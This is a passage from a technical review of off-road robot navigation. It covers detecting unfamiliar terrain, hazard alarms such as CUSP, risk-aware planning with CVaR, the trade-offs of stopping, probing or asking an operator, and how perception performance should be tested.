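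Fast adaptation can also make a hidden hazard look safer. If a vehicle drives through tall grass without a bump, SALON lowers the cost it assigns to all similar grass ahead, including any that hides a stump. Hitting a stump may not correct this, because if the stump was hidden, the stored sample looks like ordinary grass. One sample with a roughness of 1.0 among 99 with a roughness of 0.20 raises the average only to 0.21.

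## Noticing scenes unlike the training data

No training set covers everything a robot will encounter, so it would help if the software could flag unfamiliar objects or patches of ground. An ordinary classifier's probabilities don't show whether something is unfamiliar, because softmax, the formula that produces them, only compares the known classes with one another.

Suppose a network can label objects only as grass, log or rock, and it is shown a mattress in a meadow. If the network gives the three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, although the mattress is none of them.

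An unfamiliar object can even make the network more confident. The last step of a typical network multiplies the image features by fixed weights to get the scores. If another mattress triggers the same features three times as strongly, the scores become 6, 3 and 0, and the probability of grass rises to 95%. A rule that rejects predictions below 90% would catch the first mattress but miss the second. Training doesn't correct this, because it rewards high confidence on known objects and includes no unknown ones.

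### Disagreement among several networks

To detect unfamiliar terrain, an engineer can train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. Training pushes the networks to agree only on terrain like that in the data. Suppose five networks predict traction, where 1 means no slip. On familiar gravel they might predict 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. On wet clay, which was not in the training data, they might predict 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90. The average for clay, 0.59, looks like ordinary slippery ground, but the standard deviation is 0.27, compared with 0.014 on gravel.

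Dropout imitates a group of networks with a single network, run several times with random parts switched off. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) reports that groups of networks usually work better than dropout and have been a popular choice off-road. Both methods multiply the computing needed for each image. Networks trained on the same images can also share a mistake. If all the moss in those images grew on soft ground, the networks may well all classify a mossy boulder as soft.

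### Measuring how much evidence there is

The system that Cai and colleagues built needs only one network evaluation. It predicts a probability for each of several traction values, and a second part of the network estimates how densely the training data covered similar terrain. The software treats this density as an amount of evidence $n$ and mixes the prediction $p$ with a flat guess $p_0$:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{n_0\,p_0 + n\,p}{n_0 + n}$$

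Here $p_0$ gives every traction value the same probability, and $n_0$ is the number of values. Suppose there are three values, and the network predicts a 5% chance of low traction, 10% of medium and 85% of high. If $n$ is 97, the result is 6%, 11% and 83%, almost unchanged. If $n$ is 1, the result is 26%, 28% and 46%, so the planner can no longer rely on good traction. Researchers call this approach evidential learning.

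The method distinguishes between two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises, for example, when two bushes look identical but one holds the robot back and the other gives way, and more data won't remove it. The second arises on unfamiliar terrain, where the prediction is unreliable and more data would help.

On synthetic terrain, the density score was lower for the unfamiliar map cell in about 80% of random pairs of familiar and unfamiliar cells when both parts of the network trained together, and in 67% when they trained separately. An improved training loss raised this to 83%. Cai and colleagues then simulated two real forests, training on data from one and testing in the other. On two test routes chosen for their difficulty, keeping the robot off low-density terrain raised its success rate by up to 30%, but its trips took longer.

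In an outdoor trial, the system learned from five minutes of walking by the four-legged robot Spot and was tested among much taller vegetation. When the planner didn't use the novelty score, the robot tended to get stuck, and people had to steer it to where it could find a route. When the planner avoided anything that scored as less familiar than all the training data, the robot reached its goals faster. The test areas contained no short, rigid obstacles, so this trial doesn't show whether the score would reveal a stump.

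A stricter threshold also rejects more of the familiar ground. If an engineer sets it at the 5th percentile of the training data, the software will reject 5% of the terrain it learned from.

A simpler score measures how far an image patch lies from the average of the training features, scaled by their usual variation. Park and colleagues' $D^2$ does this with three measurements of the ground, but a vision foundation model may describe each patch with 384 numbers. If these are independent and normally distributed, familiar patches have a $D^2$ of about 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. An object that shifts one of the numbers by five standard deviations adds only about 25 to $D^2$, which is within the usual variation among familiar patches.

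### Testing reconstruction on lost cargo

Wild Visual Navigation measures how unfamiliar ground is by how badly a network reconstructs it. Mattamala and colleagues describe earlier examples. Richter and Roy's system switched to safer behaviour in scenes it reconstructed badly. Wellhausen's group combined vision, depth and touch to detect anomalies such as flames and water reflections.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to every pixel in the camera images from the two-wheeled robot that rode a mountain-bike trail near Zurich. A network compresses each pixel's 384 numbers from DINOv3 to 128, then reconstructs the list of 384. The confidence score is the cosine of the angle between the original and reconstructed lists, treated as vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0.72 if they are 44° apart. Pixels with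 low confidence count for less in the robot's map. When the team turned this weighting off on an indoor track, the map was gradually corrupted by errors from fast turns, when the camera swung away from the track.

There is no standard test of unknown obstacles on off-road trails, so they used Lost and Found, a set of urban road images with objects such as lost cargo. They trained their network and two established ones on ordinary street images, with the labels grouped into three classes. They then tested all three networks on 1,111 images that contained obstacles.

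| Network | Obstacle pixels labelled traversable | Confidence threshold for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Jenelten and colleagues | 35% | 0.72 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 60.2% | 1.0 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 69.4% | 1.0 |

The two established networks use softmax confidence, which can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.0 flags practically the whole image, including the road. The reconstruction score allows a choice of threshold, but 0.72 is useful only if most ordinary road scores higher. The 35% is a separate result, obtained before the software had filtered out any low-confidence pixels, so it reflects how well the network labelled the obstacles, not how well it detected that they were new.

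A confidence score for the camera image also can't prevent a collision with an obstacle that is missing from the steering software's height data. In 14 of the 67 failed trail runs that Jenelten and colleagues analysed, the robot hit narrow obstacles such as roots and thin trunks. The steering software received height samples 20 cm apart, and most of these obstacles were too small to appear in them. Another 23 runs ended when the robot left the trail and 20 when it slipped on dry gravel. In the other 10, the map was wrong, for example because it showed trees or tall grass as solid walls.

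Once people know that a scene is unfamiliar, they can sometimes train the network on it quickly. The team retrained the network when the vegetation changed with the season. On their trail images, training with 20 labelled examples gave a mean IoU of 82.6%, compared with 90.0% for 28,763 examples.

### Coping with new combinations of conditions

*OT-Drive* tries to label unfamiliar scenes correctly instead of warning that they are unfamiliar. It treats a scene as a combination of weather, time of day and road type. Suppose three small classifiers give an image an 80% probability of snow, 90% of night and 70% of a dirt road. The software gives "snow, night, dirt road" a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50, even if the training data had snow only by day. It uses these weights to blend text descriptions of all the combinations. It then aligns the camera and surface-slope features with the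 blend.

The tests held back some combinations from training. The table gives the mean IoU for drivable and undrivable areas in the ORFD dataset.

| Network | Familiar combinations | Unfamiliar combinations |
|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.25% | 68.42% |
| M2F2-Net | 91.31% | 69.01% |
| ROD | 93.73% | 88.81% |
| OT-Drive | 95.42% | 95.16% |

The unfamiliar test set has about 700 images from only two scenes. On ORAD-3D, with four unfamiliar scenes, OT-Drive scored 90.93% on familiar combinations and 89.89% on unfamiliar ones. Changing the dataset lowered the score more than the new combinations did. After training only on ORFD, the network scored about 90% on both kinds of scene in ORAD-3D, compared with 95% on ORFD.

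These results suggest that a network can cope well with new mixtures of known conditions. However, *OT-Drive* uses a fixed list of conditions, and its scene classifiers also use softmax. If dust were not on the list, the classifiers would still divide 100% of the probability among the listed kinds of weather during a dust storm.

### When novelty and danger differ

Even a perfect novelty score would not measure danger. A bed of tulips may be unlike anything in the training data and still be safe to cross. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) warns that systems based on reconstruction error can be too cautious because they may reject unfamiliar ground that the robot could cross.

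Familiar ground can be dangerous too. The stump in tall grass is one example, since the camera shows only grass that the robot has crossed many times. Another is a slope, where the danger depends partly on how the robot moves. If a robot's wheels are 50 cm apart and its centre of gravity is 40 cm above the ground, it tips over at about 32° when driving straight across a slope. Turning uphill at 2 m/s on a curve of 2 m radius adds a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², which lowers the limit to about 22°. The robot can therefore drive straight across a 25° grass bank safely, but would roll over if it made that turn on the same grass.

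A robot can avoid some hazards without judging whether they are familiar. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026), a learned controller steered a walking robot round an indoor course. In ten trials with each kind of obstacle, the robot hit none of the familiar ones, but it collided twice with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out and four times with thin hanging tubes. With an added safety filter, it had no collisions. Such a filter can help only if the sensors detect the object.

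### Learning when a person would judge driving unsafe

In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) train an alarm on human judgements of danger instead of novelty. When a person takes over from a robot, the recording shows the approach to a hazard but not the accident that would have followed. The takeover also comes late, because people often watch a situation develop before they act. So three annotators watched each recording and marked the first frame at which continuing along the path would lead into the hazard. Kang and Seo used the median of the three times as the label and call it the perception onset.

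They collected 163 such events and 329 minutes of normal driving at six sites, using a wheeled robot called a Husky. From each camera image, the planned path, its curvature and the robot's speed, a small network on top of DINOv3 predicts whether an onset will occur within four seconds. It divides the four seconds into eight steps and gives each a probability $p_b$ that the onset falls there, provided it hasn't happened already. The combined score is

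$$s = 1 - \prod_{b=1}^{8}(1 - p_b)$$

If every step has a probability of 5%, $s$ is 34%. This approach, called survival analysis, also learns from uneventful driving, because each stretch without an onset is a training example.

One high score doesn't trigger the alarm. Twice a second, the software calculates how far the score is above its usual level at that site, as a number of standard deviations $z_t$, and updates a running total:

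$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 3)$$

If $z_t$ is 5 for one frame and then returns to 0, the total rises to 2 and drops back to 0. If $z_t$ stays at 5, the total reaches 10 on the fifth frame, enough to trigger an alarm if the threshold is 10. The software sets the real threshold for each site from two minutes of normal driving, to keep false alarms to at most ten an hour.

### What CUSP and the other methods missed

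Kang and Seo tested CUSP at five new sites with 142 events and compared it with nine existing methods. They converted each existing method's output into a danger score and chose its best alarm settings. All methods had the same target for false alarms. The table includes the best four existing methods. Wild Visual Navigation combines roughness with novelty, and the adapted form of SALON measures distance from the features of normal driving. PAAD predicts failures along the planned path. FIPER checks for unfamiliar observations and widely varying actions.

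| Site | Driver | Events | CUSP | Wild Visual Navigation | PAAD | SALON | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Software | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| II | Software | 50 | 40 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| III | Person | 28 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| IV | Person | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| V | Person | 40 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| All | | 142 | 85 | 26 | 26 | 24 | 21 |

At Site II, the navigation software drove the robot into bushes and tree trunks that filled the path. The novelty-based methods made most of their detections there, although SALON missed 30 of the 50 events and Wild Visual Navigation missed 34. At the other sites, the path ahead usually looked drivable, and the danger came from banks and sideways slopes. SALON missed all 40 events at Site V, where CUSP detected 21. These results support the argument that novelty and danger differ, but the adapted methods were not designed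 as alarms, so their totals don't measure how well they navigate.

CUSP detected 44 of the 61 events at Sites I and II, but only 8 without speed and curvature. The early labels also helped, since the same network detected only 34 of the 142 events when trained on the moment of takeover instead.

The result is sensitive to other training choices. Kang and Seo gave an event's onset more weight if the robot was already tilting unusually, and 49 of the 163 onsets got no weight. When they weighted all events equally, CUSP detected 45 events instead of 85. They chose the settings using only the training sites, but the large effect of this one weighting rule makes it harder to predict how CUSP would perform on another robot.

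CUSP still missed 57 events, and a lower threshold would not recover most of them. Detection levelled off at about 80% at Site II and about 60% at Sites III to V, however many false alarms Kang and Seo allowed. They suggest that the remaining hazards were too rare in training, and note that the low camera can't see a ditch behind a crest until the robot reaches it.

Many detections came late, and only 22% of the events set off an alarm within three seconds of the onset. Of the 85 detections, 64 came more than two seconds before the person took over. With the usual braking figures, a vehicle can stop within two seconds only if it is moving at 4.5 m/s or less. The vehicle may have more time to stop than the gap between detection and takeover, because the person took over before an accident happened.

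The labels also make the score harder to interpret. The annotators knew a takeover was coming, which may have made the danger look obvious sooner than it did at the time. The test counts a false alarm if CUSP detects a hazard the driver failed to notice, or if the alarm comes one second before the marked onset.

At Sites III to V, a person drove the robot by remote control, so there was no planned path to give to CUSP. Kang and Seo instead used the path the robot later took, which a real alarm couldn't have in advance. The tests at Sites I and II avoid this problem. CUSP detected 44 of the 61 events there, compared with 20 for the best of the other methods, but 50 of the 61 events came from a single site.

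### How rare hazards make most alarms false

The actual false-alarm rates at the five sites ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour, or about 32 false alarms in 205 minutes of normal driving. There were 85 detections, so roughly 73% of the alarms were correct. But the test sites were full of hazards, with about 42 events for every hour of normal driving.

Suppose a robot meets one hazard an hour, and its alarm detects 60% of hazards but also gives ten false alarms an hour. Only about 6% of its alarms will be correct. If a rarer hazard, such as a trunk across a ditch, occurs once per 100 km, a robot travelling at 5 m/s will meet one every 5.6 hours. In that time, it will get about 56 false alarms and, on average, 0.6 correct ones.

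For half of those alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one every nine hours. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also increases missed hazards. At Sites III to V, CUSP detected about half of the events at 9.5 false alarms an hour, but only 30% at six an hour.

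## Choosing a safe action when the robot cannot tell

When hazards are rare and most alarms are false, a robot that stops for every alarm makes little progress. A designer would normally have it start with the response that delays it least, which is to slow down until it can stop within the distance it sees reliably. If it still can't tell whether the way is clear, it can move to get a better view, touch the doubtful ground gently or take another route. Stopping and asking a person come last because they usually take the most time. Any of these responses can fail, and some can put the robot in more danger than driving on.

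### Slowing down

Slowing down works if the sensors can detect the hazard at closer range. With the usual braking figures, a vehicle that reliably detects hazards up to 20 m away can stop in time at speeds up to about 9.6 m/s. If tall grass cuts that range to 5 m, the limit falls to about 4.2 m/s.

The vehicle has to start slowing before it loses sight of the ground ahead. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a self-driving car approaching a crest, where its sensor range can shrink from 50 m to 15 m. The planner slows the car early enough to stop if a stationary vehicle is hidden just beyond its view. With the braking figures used here, the safe speed falls from about 16 to 8 m/s, even if the road behind the crest is clear.

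Crude rules about when to slow down can waste a lot of time. In *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2025), a simulated vehicle drops to 2 m/s as soon as a high-cost area comes within sensor range, even if its planned path doesn't cross that area. If a robot normally drives at 6 m/s and such areas are in range for a third of a 1 km trip, the trip takes 278 seconds instead of 167.

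Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, describe earlier software for a full-size off-road vehicle that used similar rules to cap its speed according to how near or dense the hazards were. The rules were hard to tune, worked poorly in new places and made the vehicle too cautious, partly because they took little account of direction. The new software predicts how far the vehicle might drift from a planned path and penalises that drift only where it could be dangerous. For example, a possible drift of 50 cm matters when a tree is 40 cm away, but not in an open field. Gibson and colleagues report that the vehicle now drives faster and more safely.

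If the sensors can't detect a hazard from any distance, as with a rock in dense grass, slowing down doesn't prevent a collision, but it does reduce the damage, since halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter. But a lower speed can make a crossing harder. In the earlier example of the ditch that a small car could jump, the cost rises from 0.01 at 6 m/s to 0.9 at 3 m/s.

### Moving for a better view

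A robot can often see behind an object by moving sideways. Suppose a bush 1 m wide stands 5 m ahead and hides a strip of ground 2 m wide at 10 m. If the robot moves 2 m to the right, the hidden strip shifts 2 m to the left, so the robot can see all the ground the bush was hiding at that distance.

A movable camera can also show a robot more of its surroundings. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026), the best system with a movable camera observed 63% of its surroundings on the way to its goal, compared with about 27% for a fixed camera. Much of that extra space may not matter to the route. In *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026), a robot with a camera on its arm chooses views based on how uncertain each part of the map is and how much that part matters to the path.

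No viewpoint reveals a stump in the middle of a thick bush. Moving sideways also takes the robot over ground it may not have checked. If the ambiguous object is a ditch, the robot sees the bottom best from the edge, where a mistake is most dangerous.

### Testing the ground by touch

*Walking on TacTip toes* (2020) points out that remote sensors can't measure how far a surface will give way, or its shape under long grass, leaves or snow. A legged robot can press on the ground before putting its weight there. Medeiros, Dessy and colleagues (2025), in *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain*, programmed a four-legged robot to do this without special foot sensors. The software plans the next stride and calculates the largest and smallest forces the foot will exert in each direction. The foot then applies each of these forces for a tenth of a second.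 If the ground gives way, the robot pulls the foot back and tries another spot. The robot crossed rocky ground and platforms built to collapse.

During each test, the robot must be able to balance on its other three legs. Leaning towards the probing foot would let it press harder but also make a fall more likely if the ground collapsed. Medeiros and colleagues prioritize balance, so the test force may be slightly lower than the stride requires. *Traversability analysis with vision and terrain probing for safe legged robot navigation* (2022) avoids this problem by using a separate arm to probe the ground while the robot stands on all its feet.

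Probing is slow. To stop within 20 cm of first contact, a wheeled robot must stay within the earlier limit of 0.36 m/s. At that speed it needs 56 seconds to cross 20 m of grass, compared with about 3 seconds at 6 m/s. The robot shouldn't probe at all if the object might be a person, and it can't safely use its front wheels to find the edge of a ditch.

### Deciding whether to go round

A planner compares the penalty for crossing doubtful ground with the penalty for a detour. Suppose a map cell probably contains only grass but may hide a log. Crossing it has a 90% chance of a penalty of 1 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 10, so the mean penalty is 1.9. If the detour has a penalty of 4, a planner that uses the mean drives through the grass.

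A more cautious planner can use CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average cost over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. For a fraction $q$,

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} C(u)\,du$$

where $C(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of the outcomes do not exceed. For the worst fifth, $q$ is 0.2. Half of that fifth consists of outcomes that cost 10, and the other half of outcomes that cost 1:

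$$\frac{0.1 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.2} = 5.5$$

The cell now costs more than the detour, so the planner goes round.

CVaR can't compensate for a network that assigns almost no probability to a hazard. Suppose the network gives a patch of ordinary-looking grass a 99.9% chance of a penalty of 1 and a 0.1% chance of a penalty of 100, because it might hide a stump. The worst fifth of outcomes averages only 1.5, so the planner sends the robot through.

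A planner can also exaggerate the risk of a long path if it calculates CVaR for each cell and adds up the results. Ten cells like the one with the possible log would add up to 55. If the cells are independent, the worst fifth of outcomes for the whole path averages only about 32, because the robot is unlikely to meet many logs on one path. The total of 55 is right only if the cells are all good or all bad together, for example because the whole patch may be a bog.

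A detour also has risks. Suppose the doubtful grass is 10 m across and hides four dangerous rocks per 1,000 m², while the surrounding meadow hides one per 1,000 m². A robot 80 cm wide has about a 3% chance of hitting a rock if it drives straight through, but about a 15% chance if it takes a 200 m detour through the meadow.

### TravSUITE's snowy course

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Field AI tested CVaR on a full-size all-terrain vehicle in *TravSUITE*. They recorded roughly four hours of expert driving at two sites in all four seasons. They trained their network on about half of it, all from the main site, and kept the rest for testing. For each map cell, the network gives a probability to each of several possible costs, and the software calculates CVaR from these. At a setting of 0, CVaR is the mean of all the possible costs, and at 0.8 it is the mean of the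 worst fifth. If the network is confident about a cell, the cell's cost hardly changes between the two settings.

During the drive, the software raises the setting slightly, for more caution, whenever the vehicle exceeds one speed, and lowers it slightly whenever the vehicle falls below another, so that it doesn't get stuck behind harmless plants. On the test course, the setting stayed at 0.8 most of the way but fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 in a few areas of denser vegetation. In the example with the possible log, lowering the setting from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the cost from 5.5 to 2.1. The vehicle therefore takes more risk where plants may hide obstacles, although it is then moving slowly.

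The snowy course was about 1.4 km long, with trails, open ground, vegetation and man-made obstacles. A safety operator took over only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The team compared four versions, including one without map completion and one with costs in the style of TerrainNet. TerrainNet, an earlier system, uses a hand-designed formula to calculate costs from predicted terrain shape and classes. The interventions in the table include the collisions.

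| Version | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravSUITE without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s | 7.66 m/s |
| TravSUITE with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s | 7.16 m/s |
| TerrainNet-style costs | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s | 7.72 m/s |
| No map completion | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s | 6.84 m/s |

Traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, blocked part of the trail. The planner chose a path through the cones when it did not use CVaR. With CVaR, the network's uncertainty raised the penalty for the cones enough that the vehicle steered around them into the grass. That was the right choice on this course, but grass elsewhere could hide a stump.

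In the abstract, the team claims that combining map completion with risk estimation gives 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving. These figures fit only a comparison with the version without map completion. In that comparison, interventions fell from four to one, or 75%. The reduction reaches 80% only if that version's collision is counted as both a collision and an intervention, which gives five errors instead of four. Top speed rose by 4.7%, but average speed by only 3.7%. Compared with the same network without CVaR, average speed fell by 6%, which adds about 20 seconds to the course.

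One course is not enough to establish that CVaR prevents collisions. Even if it made no difference, and each of the two collisions was equally likely to happen in either run, both would happen in the run without CVaR a quarter of the time. A vehicle that averaged two collisions per kilometre would also complete 1.4 km without one about 6% of the time. The cones are better evidence because the costmaps show why the vehicle went round them, but cones are far easier to see than a half-buried rock. The researchers call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and want tests in other environments and on other robots.

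### Stopping to think

Stopping prevents a collision if the robot has enough room to brake, and it gives the software time to collect more data and replan. GE Research used this principle in ATVer, a robot it built for the US Army. According to GE's *Rough Rider* (2021), the robot compared each obstacle with tens of thousands of stored examples. If it couldn't recognise one confidently, it stopped to gather more data. If that didn't help, it took a low-risk action or called a person. In one forest run, it stopped in front of a fallen oak hidden in foliage, recalculated for a couple of minutes and went round the trunk.

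C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported on a demonstration of the robot in upstate New York. The robot avoided fallen branches but got wedged between two trees. It paused, tried another path and hit one of the trees. After pausing again for about ten seconds, it backed up at an angle and squeezed through. The accounts show that the robot could recover from being stuck, but neither gives a success rate or reports how often it stopped for harmless plants.

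If the sensors don't move, collecting more data may only produce more pictures of the same leaves. Stopping can also strand a vehicle in soft mud or leave it sliding on a steep bank. A military vehicle that halts in the open is exposed to attack. Reversing along its own tracks may be safer, because the vehicle has already driven over that ground.

### Asking a person

A person can help most when the camera shows an object clearly but the software can't identify it. *AnyTraverse* (Sahu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prompts an operator only when it encounters a new kind of scene or an unknown object ahead. The operator types descriptions such as "grass" or "water" and gives each a weight from −1 (impassable) to 1 (fully passable). A segmentation network finds the matching pixels. The software stores the operator's answers and reuses them in similar scenes.

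In new places, the software needed help with about 15% of images, but this fell to less than 5% once it was familiar with the surroundings. If a robot judged one image a second, 5% would mean a call every 20 seconds on average. The software also averages its uncertainty over the whole area ahead, so a small object may not trigger a call. For example, if a log with an uncertainty of 0.9 covers 2% of that area and the rest has an uncertainty of 0.1, the average is only 0.116.

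The size of the area matters too. Sahu and colleagues gave an all-terrain vehicle the smaller area meant for a four-legged robot, and the vehicle detected a drum too late to avoid it. When they gave the four-legged robot the larger area meant for the vehicle, the robot called the operator about a rock that wasn't in its way.

The operator needs a working link and time to understand the scene. Rana and colleagues note that communication is often unreliable off-road. If understanding the scene takes 10 seconds, a robot moving at 6 m/s covers 60 m, so it usually has to stop before it sends a request.

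Even then, the operator's answer may be wrong. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remote driving, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that operators judge the ground from a delayed and limited view. Operators concentrate on whatever stands out and may look straight at a hazard without recognising it, especially if they are also following a map. A heavy workload makes their judgements less consistent, though not necessarily more cautious. They may also accept a bad route because they trust the robot too much, or override a good one because they trust it too little. They also can't see a rock that grass hides from the robot's camera.

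Operators also differ in how much risk they accept. In *PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 people each drove a robot remotely 15 times over a hillside near Beijing, with slopes of up to 30° and ditches 10 to 20 cm deep. The drivers saw a camera feed and data on the vehicle's motion but couldn't feel it tilt or shake. They could take a direct route over steep ground or a longer one over gentler slopes. A network trained on these drives learned to recommend routes for bolder or more cautious operators.

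| Setting | Smallest gap to an obstacle | Recommended speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.18 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Neutral | 0.35 m | 0.68 m/s |
| Cautious | 0.62 m | 0.43 m/s |

At these speeds, 100 m takes 93 seconds on the bold setting and 233 seconds on the cautious one. Meng and colleagues calculated the routes from recorded drives, so the figures show how much caution can vary but not which setting is safest.

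Such recommendations might make the operator's job easier. Participants rated their expected workload at 34.7 out of 100 without them and 22.2 after seeing them. However, everyone gave the ratings in the same order, so Meng and colleagues don't claim that the recommendations caused the drop.

### How many needless stops are worthwhile

A robot that stops more readily misses fewer hazards but makes more needless stops. If a stop costs $C_s$ and hitting a hazard costs $C_h$, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard is greater than

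$$p = \frac{C_s}{C_h}$$

Suppose a stop takes 2 minutes and recovering a damaged robot takes 5 hours. The threshold for stopping is then a 0.67% chance of damage. At exactly that probability, 149 of every 150 stops would be needless, yet stopping would lose no more time on average than driving on.

The best setting therefore depends on how serious a collision would be. The table shows the average time lost to stops and collisions at three settings, assuming the route has one real hazard.

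| Setting | Needless stops | Chance of detecting the hazard | Time lost if a collision costs 1 hour | 5 hours | 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 | 50% | 35 min | 155 min | 1,505 min |
| Medium | 10 | 80% | 34 min | 82 min | 622 min |
| Cautious | 40 | 95% | 85 min | 97 min | 232 min |

The medium setting loses the least time if a collision counts as 1 or 5 lost hours, and the cautious setting loses the least if it counts as 50. A designer can't sensibly express an injury to a person as lost time, so a robot may need a separate rule to stop for anything that might be a person.

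Frequent false alarms can also make people less careful. If 40 needless calls lead an operator to let the robot proceed at one in ten real hazards, the cautious setting prevents about 86% of collisions instead of 95%. If each collision wastes 5 hours, the average loss with this setting rises from 97 to about 125 minutes.

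## Testing whether a robot sees well enough

Tests should measure a robot's detection rate, the number of hazards it detects divided by the number it meets, because how cautious the robot should be depends on it. A log should count as one hazard, however many camera frames it appears in, and as detected only if the robot detects it with enough room to stop. With the usual braking figures, a robot moving at 10 m/s needs more than 15 m to stop, so a log it first detects 15 m away counts as missed, even if the robot tracks it perfectly from then on.

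An overall detection rate can mislead in the same way as an average over classes. Suppose a robot detects 78 of 80 logs in the open and 5 of 20 in tall grass. Its overall rate is 83%, but its rate in grass is 25%. A tester should therefore report the rate separately for each type of hazard, size, distance and kind of cover.

*RoadRunner* (2024) shows why distance matters. It compares a learned traversability map with the output of an older system, X-Racer. X-Racer did well close to the vehicle, but beyond 25 m RoadRunner had the higher F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

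$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real hazards that it finds. *RoadRunner* states that X-Racer detected all nearby hazards correctly and cites a precision of 1.0, but precision doesn't measure missed hazards. A system that marks two of ten rocks and nothing else would also have a precision of 1.0, with a recall of 0.2 and an F1 score of 0.33.

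The reference map can also hide misses. *RoadRunner* notes that X-Racer's output at close range roughly matches the reference used for scoring. If X-Racer overlooks a rock even from close by, the reference may omit it too, and neither system would be penalized for missing it.

### Staging the hazards

Staged hazards are more practical for testing than natural ones, because a tester may drive for days without meeting a natural hazard and can't count a hidden rock that nobody noticed. The tester places a log of known size at a measured spot and drives the robot towards it at working speed, then repeats this with the log in tall grass, under leaves, in the shadow of a tree and under snow, changing one condition at a time to find out which one makes the robot fail. Some passes should have no log, because otherwise a robot that stops for every dark patch gets a perfect score.

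A robot that detects the log in all of 10 independent passes could still have a true detection rate of only 74%, since a robot with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Showing a rate of at least 95% by the same standard takes 59 passes without a miss. Testing three sizes of log in five conditions would then take 885 passes, or about 74 hours at five minutes each. The tester also needs to vary the log, the light and the direction of approach, because 59 passes at one log are nearly the same test repeated.

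Staged tests don't show how often the robot will meet such hazards at work, and they include only hazards that someone thought of. Testing at a site kept out of training can expose hazards that no one anticipated. The engineers must also not use that site to choose alarm thresholds or planner settings. If they retrain the robot after watching it fail there, the site is no longer new for the next test.

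Safety standards also use staged objects. ISO 18497, the international standard for automated farm machinery, treats obstacle detection as a safety function, meaning the machine has to detect people and other obstacles and reach a safe state before it harms them. A draft of the standard specified a barrel-shaped test object. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) trained a network to find that barrel in camera images. The network's precision was 99.9% in row crops and 90.8% during grass mowing, but it did not detect people or other obstacles in the images. They conclude that the barrel can't ensure safety when a machine relies on cameras.

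A barrel also stands above the ground, so detecting one is not evidence that a machine can detect a ditch. ISO published the standard in 2018 and replaced it in 2024 with a four-part series that includes separate parts on obstacle protection and verification. Another standard, ISO 17757, covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines and starts from a risk assessment. Developers of forest robots still have to choose test logs, rocks and holes that match the robot's ground clearance and speed.

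### Counting stops, interventions and collisions

False stops per kilometre measure how much time a robot wastes, but a robot that detects nothing also has no false stops. The figure also depends on the course. The simpler ditch controller that Han and colleagues tested had four false alarms per kilometre on one course and none on another. They say false alarms were less likely on the second course because real ditches were so close together.

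Interventions are harder to compare because researchers define them differently. Han and colleagues define an intervention as a manual manoeuvre, such as a quick stop, that the safety operator makes because the vehicle has made a poor or dangerous decision. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) also counts cases where the robot commits to a route from which it can't reach the goal without doubling back, so a robot that takes five dead ends would have the same score as one that nearly hits five trees.

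The number of interventions also depends on the safety driver's judgement. A nervous driver takes over early, which makes the robot look worse, and nobody learns whether it would have braked in time. Each takeover also leaves a stretch of ground untested. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) reports that an early mail-delivery vehicle at the University of California, San Diego, needed an intervention every 380 m, with each lasting 23 m on average. A person therefore drove about 6% of the way, probably including many of the places where the software most needed testing. The paper also maps the interventions, which can show whether one awkward corner caused most of them.

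Collisions need to be counted separately from safety-driver interventions because a driver can't prevent a collision with a rock that nobody can see. Adding the two counts together can also distort a result. On the TravSUITE course, counting one collision twice raised the measured improvement from 75% to 80%. A driver in a following vehicle may not notice a light impact, so it helps to record the robot's vertical acceleration and inspect its underside after each run.

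These counts don't measure perception if the robot already knows where the obstacles are. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size Polaris drove itself off-road using only a satellite and inertial positioning unit. Its information about the terrain and obstacles came from a 3D model made beforehand. This is a reasonable way to test steering and rollover protection, but viewers could easily mistake a video of the drive for evidence that the vehicle can see.

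### How many clean kilometres are enough

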